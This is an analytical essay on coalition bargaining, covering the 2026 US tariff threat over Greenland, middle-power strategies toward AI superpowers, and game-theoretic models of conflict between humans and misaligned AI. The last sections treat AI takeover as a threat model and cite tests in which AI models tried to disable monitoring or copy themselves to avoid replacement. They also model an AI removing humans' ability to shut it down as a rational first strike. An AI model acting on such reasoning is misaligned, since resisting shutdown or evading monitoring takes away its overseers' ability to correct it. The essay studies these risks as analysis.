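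The answer to companies' concerns is less complete. If Japan withheld silver powder, its producers would lose their main customer, which might not return. Saori Katada (2026), in *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It*, argues that multinational firms would find ways around the restrictions. She adds that China seldom announces its coercion, so members would have trouble agreeing on when to retaliate. Most Asian economies also rely on production networks that run through China, and they do not want to name it as an enemy. She fears that retaliation would start an arms race in trade restrictions and split the world economy.

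Katada prefers diversification. After China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and recycled more, and in four years it cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from over 90 per cent to between 50 and 60 per cent. Diversification makes a state less vulnerable if bargaining fails, and it does not need a coalition, because the state that pays for it gets most of the benefit. Cha calls such measures necessary but defensive, since they protect some supply chains without discouraging the next attempt at coercion.

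China can diversify as well. The United States, the European Union and Japan accounted for 35 per cent of the value of China's trade dependencies in 2022, down from 73 per cent in 2001, according to a white paper by Leshner (2026). If that decline continues, a coalition that forms only when it is needed will have less leverage over China.

### The American pressure over Greenland, 2026

The United States would supply nearly a third of the leverage in Cha's proposed group, but in January 2026 it threatened three of the other seven members with tariffs. President Donald Trump wanted to take over Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom that hosts an American missile-warning base, and that month he refused to rule out economic pressure or military force. According to *EU seeks to reassure a Trump-rattled Greenland* (Cook, 2026), Denmark and seven allies sent small groups of soldiers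 to the island, officially for exercises but really to support Danish sovereignty.

On 17 January Trump announced extra tariffs of 10 per cent on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain. The tariffs would start on 1 February and last until the United States could buy Greenland. They could rise to 25 per cent in June, according to TVI's *Europa ameaça retaliação após ultimato de Trump pela Gronelândia*.

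President Macron urged the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since 2023 that the EU had never applied. Semafor's *Europe weighs response to Trump's tariff threat over Greenland* (2026) notes that the law's designers had China in mind. The law allows the EU to answer economic pressure by limiting a country's access to public contracts or restricting trade in services. The United States sells more services to Europe than it buys. The European Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, after which national governments decide by qualified majority (15 of the 27 members, with 65 per cent of the population) whether coercion has taken place. Because the decision does not require unanimity, a stronger party cannot block the law's use by winning over a single member, but the procedure is slow against tariffs that start in two weeks.

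The EU also had a package of retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, according to DW. Its members disagreed about using either. The Straits Times' *Trump's Greenland tariffs prompt calls for unprecedented EU countermeasures* reports that some diplomats thought it was the wrong time to escalate. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was closer to Trump than most and had sent no troops. She called the tariffs a mistake and phoned him. The largest group in the European Parliament said it could not yet approve a trade deal that would remove many EU duties on American goods.

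*Keep ice cool* (2026), an analysis from the European think tank ECFR, advised against retaliatory tariffs. It reported that American importers were absorbing 96 per cent of the cost of American tariffs and argued that European buyers would likewise pay for European ones. It suggested that the EU could do more damage at less cost to itself by restricting American social media platforms, for which Europe is a major market. It also pointed out that American tariffs on six EU countries would be easy to avoid, because goods move freely within the EU and exporters could ship them through a neighbour such as Belgium.

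On 21 January Trump said at Davos that he would not use force, and withdrew the tariff threat a few hours later. He cited a "framework of a future deal" with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, but did not give its terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Tariff Threat After 'Framework' Greenland Deal* (2026).

Negotiations continued until September, when the leaders of the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement in New York. The text, published by the White House (2026), supplements an earlier defence treaty. The United States may set up new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, and only NATO members may have bases on the island, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đan Mạch thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Mỹ và Greenland* (2026). Greenland stays under Danish sovereignty, and the agreement would remain in force if Greenland became independent. Greenland's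 parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Denmark's parliament approved it unanimously on 19 November, according to Jacobsen and Little's *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict* (2026).

### Denmark alone and Denmark with allies

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, wrote several games about the dispute to test how language models play the governments involved. In the first, the United States and Denmark choose at the same time. The table gives the American payoff first:

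| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| United States offers partnership | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| United States applies pressure | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by applying pressure, whatever Denmark does. Under pressure, Denmark gets a payoff of 1 if it accepts and 0 if it resists, so it accepts.

The second game adds NATO allies, who must decide whether to help enforce the rule that members do not coerce each other. An ally joins if

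δB − K/(n + 1) + βΔx > αW − γ(n/N)P.

On the left, δB is the value an ally places on upholding the rule, K is the cost of enforcement, which it shares with the n other allies who join, and βΔx is what it gains from standing by a partner. On the right, αW is the benefit of keeping quiet, and the last term is the shame of staying out, which grows with the share of the N allies who have joined. Suppose that δB is 2, K is 12, βΔx, αW and γP are each 1, and N is 8. An ally then joins if at least four others do. If the United States doubles the reward for keeping quiet, an ally joins only if at least six others do. When each ally expects the rest to stay out, nobody joins and Denmark is back in the first game.

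Adl and Williams assumed these payoffs rather than measuring them, and their conclusions depend on them. Their formula gives the benefit of upholding the rule only to allies that help enforce it, but an ally that kept quiet would also be safer if others enforced the rule. If it got the same benefit, it would not join in the example, however many partners it had among the eight. The first game is just as sensitive to its payoffs. If allied retaliation lowered the United States' payoff by 2 whenever it applied pressure, the United States would do better to offer partnership. But Denmark would then refuse even partnership, because the game gives it a payoff of 3 for refusing.

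### What made Trump withdraw the threat

The reversal may show that joint resistance deterred the United States, but the events took place within five days and have other possible explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that the tariff announcement set off a mass sell-off in the markets on 20 January, the day before Trump backed down. ECFR had noted that the Supreme Court might soon rule many of his tariffs illegal, and that 92 per cent of Americans opposed taking Greenland by force. Rutte may also have offered something Trump wanted. These causes are hard to separate, because investors may have sold partly out of fear of European retaliation.

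The EU never used its countermeasures, so nobody knows whether its divided members would have agreed to use them. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said only that they had "stayed on the table". We also can't know how Denmark would have fared alone. Allied support had a downside, since Trump threatened the tariffs in response to the joint deployment. But he threatened all eight countries, which gave the other seven a direct stake in the outcome. Threatening only Denmark might have kept them out.

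The agreement leaves room for disagreement about who won. Trump did not get the ownership of Greenland he had demanded, but he claimed "permanent control over security" on the island, according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.* (2026). The Danish political scientist Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen expects the United States to use the agreement to seek more influence over security and natural resources, as Mediafax's *Danemarca aprobă în unanimitate acordul lui Trump privind Groenlanda* (2026) reports. Other experts think the agreement adds little to the military rights the United States already had. Denmark had accepted American bases in Greenland since 1951 and might have agreed to new ones without any threat. If so, the American pressure and the resistance to it may not have changed the terms very much.

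## Middle powers facing the leading AI states

A country that gives way in a trade dispute can find new markets and resist harder next time. It may not get another chance to resist if the stronger party is building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States and China lead AI development, ahead of middle powers such as Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea, which have economic or military weight but are not superpowers. These countries make much of the equipment the leaders need, but have few other ways to influence what the leaders do with it.

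### The Vassal's Wager

Analysts who modelled an unrestrained race to superintelligence in 2025 expected that one superpower would win, humans would lose control of their AI systems, or a state that was falling behind would attack the leader's programme and start a major war. Middle powers can neither win such a race nor stop it alone. They can ally themselves with a superpower, a strategy the analysts call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the patron has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war on the way. If the chances of these were 50, 80 and 80 per cent, the strategy would have a 32 per cent chance of success. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if its patron stopped respecting its sovereignty.

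The model assumes that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals even if they combine. The reasoning is that once AI systems do most AI research, the best systems improve fastest. Suppose the leader's systems start out twice as good as a follower's and improve by 10 per cent a month at first, while the follower's improve by 5 per cent, and each side's rate rises in proportion to the quality of its systems. After five months the leader's systems are 2.75 times as good. The ratio would stay at 2 if both sides improved by 10 per cent a month throughout, and it would shrink if the follower could copy the leader's methods.

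*The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes the reasoning behind American policy towards China as a bet that if the United States reached human-level AI first, any leverage it had lost over China would be trivial. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, treat the size of the lead as an open question. They advise middle powers to watch the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-source models. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the incentive and the ability to restrict access to the best systems. A country that loses access when the gap is small can switch to an alternative that is nearly as good.

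Middle powers experienced this dependence in June 2026. The American developer Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and of Fable, a more limited public version. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government also kept OpenAI from releasing a new model to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

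### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

An alternative to the Vassal's Wager, proposed by the same analysts in late 2025, is for middle powers to form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an earlier draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, instead has the United States and China lead the coalition and serve as the first members of its governing council. The middle-power proposal would work alongside a system of inspections like MIRI's, and mainly adds a way to pressure states that refuse to join.

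Members of the agreement would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of AI services from them. If a state pursued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system, members would impose stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence. The agreement would specify in advance the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one. All members would act at the same time, which would spread the target's retaliation among them and make it harder to blame any one government.

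The claim of self-defence is the most contentious part. The UN Charter recognises a right to self-defence when an armed attack occurs, but governments disagree about how far it covers attacks that have not yet begun. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft recognises a similar right to narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. But such an operation would be far less dangerous if both superpowers supported it than if it targeted one of them.

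### What the 20 per cent threshold does

The agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. This threshold addresses the coordination problem. Suppose the restrictions set each participating country back 2 units, and every country gains 5 units in safety if at least ten take part. A country that acted first would lose 2 and gain nothing. If it instead signed a pledge that took effect at ten signatures, it would get 0 if too few others signed and 3 if enough did. Signing in public also lets each government see how many others are willing.

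Countries still have an incentive to free ride under the threshold. Once ten others have signed, an eleventh country gets 3 by joining and 5 by staying out. The trade restrictions are meant to remove this incentive. If exclusion from members' markets lowers an outsider's payoff by 3, the eleventh country gets only 2 by staying out, so it joins. The analysts expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually, they argue, each superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last one outside would face isolation from the rest of the world.

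The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The table gives rough shares for 2025, with output at market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same group with India | 34% | 27% |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa | 36% | 21% |

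Rich allies could not activate the agreement without India or several other large developing countries. This requirement would make the agreement harder to dismiss as a rich countries' club, but the developing countries would have to give up AI services from American and Chinese companies, and many of them are counting on cheap AI for growth.

### Objections to the coalition

A superpower can put pressure on members one at a time. In the example, a member gets 3 from staying in, but only 1 if the United States imposes a tariff costing it 2. If it leaves and the coalition survives, it gets 2, which is the benefit of the safety the others provide minus the cost of exclusion. An American offer of AI access worth another 2 would raise this to 4. To keep the member from leaving, the coalition would then need a penalty of more than 3 in addition to the cost of exclusion. One of the proposal's supporters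 responded to this objection by suggesting very heavy penalties for defection. He also argued that a government would be hard to bribe if it truly expected superintelligence to cause human extinction or leave one superpower in permanent control of everyone else. Heavy penalties might keep members in, but they would also discourage governments from signing. The belief in these dangers would also have to survive changes of government in each member state.

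Pressure can begin long before an agreement takes effect. After trade talks between the United States and Canada collapsed in August 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said last-minute American demands had included limits on Canada's freedom to form new trade alliances, according to GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* The United States imposed a 50 per cent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it.

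Another objection is that the superpowers could rebuild the supply chains the coalition cut off. The thresholds measure economic weight and population, which are poor guides to how hard the members would be to replace. The United States needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so a coalition without these countries could meet both thresholds and still be unable to cut off much that it needs. MIRI argues that an agreement could work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But the United States is part of that supply chain too. The light source for the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines comes from San Diego, and American export rules apply to some equipment made abroad with American technology.

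An embargo would also leave the superpower with the chips it already had. Suppose its stock of chips doubles each year and better software triples what each chip can do, so its effective computing power grows sixfold a year. If the supply of chips stopped, its computing power would still grow threefold a year. After two years it would have 9 times as much as at the start instead of 36. This large reduction would give the coalition more time but would not stop the project, and the superpower would meanwhile build its own chip factories.

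The most serious objection is that a state expecting total victory will put up with almost any sanctions. Suppose a superpower with an annual output of 100 values a decisive strategic advantage at 1,000 and thinks that continuing the race raises its chance of getting one by 10 percentage points. Its expected gain from continuing is 100. An embargo that cut its output by 5 per cent for four years would cost it 20, which would deter it only if it thought continuing raised its chance by less than 2 points. Fear that the other superpower will win gives it even more reason to continue. Withholding chips may therefore do more by lowering the superpower's chance of success than by damaging its economy.

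The proposal's supporters largely accept this. They say the agreement depends on early adoption, while superintelligence still seems distant, and that a late agreement will require more extreme measures. The supporter who answered the objection about defection hoped that economic measures could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. So when the coalition is most needed, its success depends on a threat of force.

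### Selling indispensable inputs for access

Many writers prefer that middle powers trade with the leader rather than try to stop it. The think tank Chatham House suggests that states with existing industrial strengths make themselves indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such leverage is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Anton Leicht asks what each country would contribute to an economy dominated by AI and what strategic leverage it would have. The contribution matters because AI companies have less reason to offer their full services in a country where no profitable industry uses them. Leicht favours a division of labour in which American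 companies build the frontier models and US allies supply other parts of the chain, as Reed reports from an interview with him.

Forethought proposes an explicit exchange. Middle powers would supply chips and diplomatic support to help the United States stay ahead of China. In return, they would demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres, invest in AI companies and adopt AI widely, so that those companies would lose more by cutting them off. If the United States refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

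Suppose that a deal exchanging chips for access is worth 100 in total and that neither side has an alternative. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each side gets 50. If the middle powers could get 30 by dealing with China instead, their share would rise to 65. But if the United States would respond by withdrawing military protection worth 50 to them, turning to China would leave them at −20, which is worse than having no deal. Their threat to turn to China would then not be credible, and their share would fall back to 50. If the United States could also get 40 by building its own factories, their share would fall to 30. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, the most important suppliers, all depend on American protection, which makes it hard for them to use their leverage.

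Uniting could lower the suppliers' share, as it does for indispensable workers. If the United States needed the Dutch machines, the Taiwanese chips and the Korean memory, the Shapley value would give the three suppliers three quarters of the gain if they bargained separately and half if they formed a single bloc. But the formula leaves out threats to withdraw protection or impose tariffs, which a bloc would be better able to withstand.

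Brookings opposes any use of supplies as a threat. It notes that American technology depends on European, Japanese and South Korean equipment and materials, but argues that presenting this as leverage would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It would rather make the mutual dependence visible and let each side draw its own conclusions. This is safer while the United States wants a good relationship, but it gives middle powers no clear response if access ends anyway.

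Any such deal also has a commitment problem, because a United States with superintelligence might no longer need its suppliers. Forethought suggests giving allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States would have to accept this vulnerability and leave it in place, even though it would have a strong incentive to remove it once it could do so safely.

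As a further safeguard, middle powers could demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than them. Forethought acknowledges that the promise would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with another, which would mean permanently giving it political and military power. The other countries would also need to know that the system could resist the American government, and they could not learn this by inspecting how developers had trained it.

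### Building a joint alternative

Middle powers that do not trust a patron could build a frontier model together. Leicht treats this as a fallback if bargaining fails. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expects it to rise by $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a project begun two years late would cost $900 billion. Without delay, that is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $700 billion that Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026. Forethought advises against trying because catching up would be so hard.

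Brookings recommends pooling a smaller set of capabilities, which it calls modular sovereignty. Members would share computing facilities, some large training runs and protected access to industrial data, but each would control its own applications. They would concentrate on robotics and critical infrastructure such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers may pay more for a supplier they trust. Governments would create demand by committing part of their purchasing to members' products. Public purchasing in the EU totals about €2 trillion a year, while the bloc's current programme for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion in public money. Brookings wants major decisions to require a supermajority, so that no single member could block them.

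Pooling would only partly reduce dependence. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. The United States could restrict these chips as it restricted Mythos. But Noetra could keep running chips it had already received, and cheap open-source models would give members a fallback. A cut-off would therefore do less damage to them than to a country that rented everything from abroad.

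According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House lists alignment with one superpower as another option, along with hedging between several suppliers. Alignment may be the best choice for a small country with no scarce inputs, particularly if AI progress is slow. But if one superpower gains a decisive advantage, alignment becomes the Vassal's Wager.

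### Threatening to sabotage the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes another form of deterrence between rivals, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try to dominate the others. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but the threat works mainly by denial, which means preventing the project from succeeding, rather than by punishment.

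A weaker state could in principle use the same threat, since it need not build frontier AI to damage a data centre. But it must detect the attempt in time, have a working means of sabotage and be willing to use it. If the chances of meeting these conditions are 50, 60 and 50 per cent respectively, it would stop the project 15 per cent of the time. With five such states acting independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 per cent. If all five relied on the same intelligence, they would all miss the same half of the attempts, and the chance would fall to 42 per cent. Better weapons could not raise this chance above 50 per cent without better detection.

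Detection is difficult because much progress comes from better algorithms, which leave little for a satellite to see. Developers can also spread training across several sites or put it in hardened facilities. Red lines are hard to draw because AI systems may take over research gradually, with no clear point at which a rival must act, whereas a nuclear test is a distinct event. Critics also doubt that a state would start a conflict with a superpower over a danger that had not yet appeared. By the time the danger was plain enough to justify the risk, it might be too late for sabotage. A badly timed threat to attack could also persuade the leader to strike first or hide its project.

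The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal that extends this idea, tries to give weaker states a reliable way to intervene. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few closely monitored sites, far from cities. Member states would hold remote off-switches, and perhaps 30 per cent of members acting together could shut the sites down. As a last resort, any state could attack the sites with its own weapons. If the organisation had twenty members and each had a 0.4 probability of voting to stop a dangerous project, at least six would vote to stop it 87 per cent of the time, but a majority of at least eleven would do so only 13 per cent of the time. Under the six-vote rule, a superpower protecting its project would have to keep fifteen members from voting against it.

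These odds, like those for allies voting on nuclear retaliation, assume that members vote independently, which is unlikely if several have the same patron. And the off-switches would exist only after the United States and China had agreed to give up control of most of their computing power. To bring about that agreement, the proposal's author suggests that Britain, France and other European states announce in advance that dangerous AI development could lead to trade restrictions, cyberattacks and eventually missile strikes. France's nuclear weapons would discourage a nuclear response, and the author points out that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking one. But Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, while France would be attacking an ally over what that ally might do later. The author is uncertain whether the approach would do more good than harm.

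### The coalitions of late 2026

No middle-power coalition with penalties of this kind existed by late November 2026. The nearest thing to one was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norway and Finland issued in September with eighteen other countries and the European Commission. The text, published by the Finnish president's office, calls for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and work towards an international institution, but it includes no consequences for companies or superpowers that refuse. The twenty countries have roughly 15 per cent of the world's output and 6 per cent of its population, so even a binding agreement among them would have missed both thresholds in the 2025 proposal.

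Leaders from 31 countries took part in a follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Their experts are now due to study possible international mechanisms. Britain did not sign the September call, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), but it agreed separately with Norway in November to cooperate on AI security, defence and computing power. Six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also signed a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

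Members could enforce such requirements by refusing market access to companies that don't comply. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr recommend this in an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). It would require less of governments than a general embargo, and companies could comply without their own government's consent. It would be weakest against a company that cared more about reaching superintelligence first than about foreign sales.

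The superpowers have been quicker to organise coalitions. The American-led Pax Silica, which covers AI supply chains from minerals to models, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July with 29 founding members. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft US State Department letter saying that Pax Silica's signatories cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The wording seems aimed at China's organisation but is broad enough to cover an independent middle-power coalition. Kazakhstan joined both superpowers' groups within weeks, as Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports, and then signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. It has minerals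 and cheap electricity that both sides want, which may be why neither has yet made it choose.

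## Humans, and weaker AI systems, facing a more capable AI

A superpower that races for superintelligence is made up of people, who need food, pay and the cooperation of others. An AI system pursuing its own goals might need much less from its opponents. Researchers call a system misaligned if its goals conflict with what humans want, and they have no reliable way to prevent misalignment. Whether humans could deter such a system or reach terms with it depends on how much more capable it is than they are, and on what it would lose by fighting.

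### The bargaining model with an AI on one side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model of war to misaligned AI systems that have broadly human abilities and can anticipate what others will do. In his version, war destroys a share d of the disputed resources and the winner takes the rest. If the AI wins with probability p, it expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side expects a share of 0.4 from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range always equals d, because a settlement preserves the share that war would destroy.

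Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would have unusual trouble finding such a division, partly because they may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.6 and humans put it at 0.3. The AI demands a share of at least 0.48 and humans will concede at most 0.44, so no deal is possible. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' estimate by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here.

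Such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. There have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and a weapon that harms one side, such as a virus, may do nothing to the other. METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, said in May 2026 that its results were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, a level the best system had already reached. Two equally uncertain sides could still agree on the odds, but Goldstein doubts they would, because they may analyse evidence differently and each has reason to bluff. Many people also think of AI as a tool and may not consider that it could win.

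The second difficulty is that AI systems keep improving. Suppose humans and an AI must divide resources worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war in either year would destroy a fifth of the resources from then on and give the winner the rest. Humans would win with probability 0.9 this year but only 0.2 next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1.36, which is all of this year's resources plus the 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 that the AI would concede next year rather than fight. They therefore attack, and an AI that foresees this may attack first. If their chance of winning fell only to 0.4, peace could bring them up to 1.52, and a deal would be possible. Sudden jumps in ability are therefore more dangerous than steady progress, and Goldstein expects jumps, particularly if AI systems start to improve themselves.

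Some of the things the two sides would most want to bargain over also change their relative strength. The AI weakens its position in every later negotiation if it agrees to keep an off-switch, and humans weaken theirs if they let it improve itself. Even a compromise that allows a little self-improvement shifts some power to the AI.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He models this as a coordination problem in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side holds back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have often kept wars limited by relying on what Schelling called focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the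 difference between nuclear and conventional weapons.

Many of these lines depend on a similarity between the two sides. Armies spare the enemy's civilians partly to protect their own, but an AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating similarities, for example by separating civilian from military AI systems or by giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests adapting an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

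### If the AI is far ahead

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human power. He writes that models of this kind don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. But some parts of the argument still apply when the gap is fairly large.

If the AI would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy 1 per cent of the resources, a bargaining range still exists, but humans can get at most 2 per cent. A small disagreement about the AI's chance of winning is then enough to prevent a deal. Humans who thought the AI had a 95 per cent chance would refuse to concede more than about 95 per cent of the resources, while the AI would demand at least 98. Information failures could therefore cause a war even when both sides know the AI is much stronger.

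Shifting power is mostly dangerous earlier, while humans can still win and so have reason to attack. Once that time has passed, a preventive war offers them almost nothing, but the AI's own commitment problem remains. It may promise humans 2 per cent today and later find a way to fight without losses, and it would then gain nothing by giving them a share to keep the peace.

Focal points would help least. They work when each side prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint. An AI with little to fear from an unrestricted human attack might not have that preference, and a shared understanding of the limits would then give it no reason to observe them.

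### Why both sides might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask how the law affects the risk of such a conflict. They focus on AI systems that could do humans great harm but could not be sure of defeating them. The table gives the human payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans do not attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

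Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and the AI can attack by permanently removing humans' ability to interfere. The payoffs are based on the assumptions that the winner takes the resources the loser would have used, that striking first is an advantage, and that a war in which both attack destroys the most. Each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

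Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes the two sides into this game. AI systems are property, and their owners may delete them. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The company gets the whole benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. The system can also expect courts, police and perhaps armies to take the company's side. A threat to punish it for resisting adds little, because it expects to be shut down even if it complies, and so the threat lacks the assurance that Schelling thought necessary.

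There is some evidence that AI systems would resist being replaced. In tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that developers planned to replace them with systems that had different goals. Some tried to disable their monitoring or copy themselves to another computer. The scenarios were artificial, and the systems could not have won a real conflict.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs. If a surprise attack were worth less than 3,000 to each side, for example because it would probably fail, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Making a takeover hard could therefore change the game without changing the law.

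### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

One legal remedy would be to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down without good reason. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a transfer from humans to an AI that submits to their control. If control is worth 5,000 to humans and they give up 1,500 of it, the AI gets 1,500 by submitting and only 1,000 by fighting, so it submits. But if control is worth only 3,999, no transfer works. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to submit, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, and if they do leave it alone, the AI does better by attacking. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because the more generous it is, the more humans lose by keeping it.

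Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to go to war would be unenforceable, because the winner would control the courts. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing time in return for an AI designing a vaccine. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side and can be repeated. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

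Salib and Goldstein don't account for people usually valuing later gains less, and say that doing so would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if the parties are very patient. If the first exchange is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction δ of the one before, the total cannot exceed 3/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.999, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3,000, and a surprise attack is still better. Peace is better only if δ is above 0.9994 or the exchanges are worth more.

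Even when peace is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, each keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If peace is worth 14,000, 10% is enough. Large gains from trade can therefore make up for low trust, but each side still needs some.

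In a 2025 extension of the game, peace is possible only if both sides depend on the trade. In the first version, the AI runs much of the economy but could manage fairly well without people. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 3,000 to humans and 4,000 to the AI. Humans would now rather keep the peace, but the AI would not, so both attack. In the second version, the AI also relies on people to maintain and expand its data centres, which raises the value of peace to 4,000 and lowers the AI's gain from a surprise attack to 3,000. Peace then becomes possible, which suggests that the AI's dependence on humans protects them much more than their dependence on the AI does.

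Salib and Goldstein cite evidence about people to support the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as the reverse. But the two sides in these cases needed the same things to live and had roughly the same abilities, so we can infer little from this evidence about a trading partner that could soon do without the other.

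### What comparative advantage guarantees

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything. Their argument rests on the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which a party gains from leaving a task to someone else if its own time or equipment is worth more in another use. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. She therefore gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

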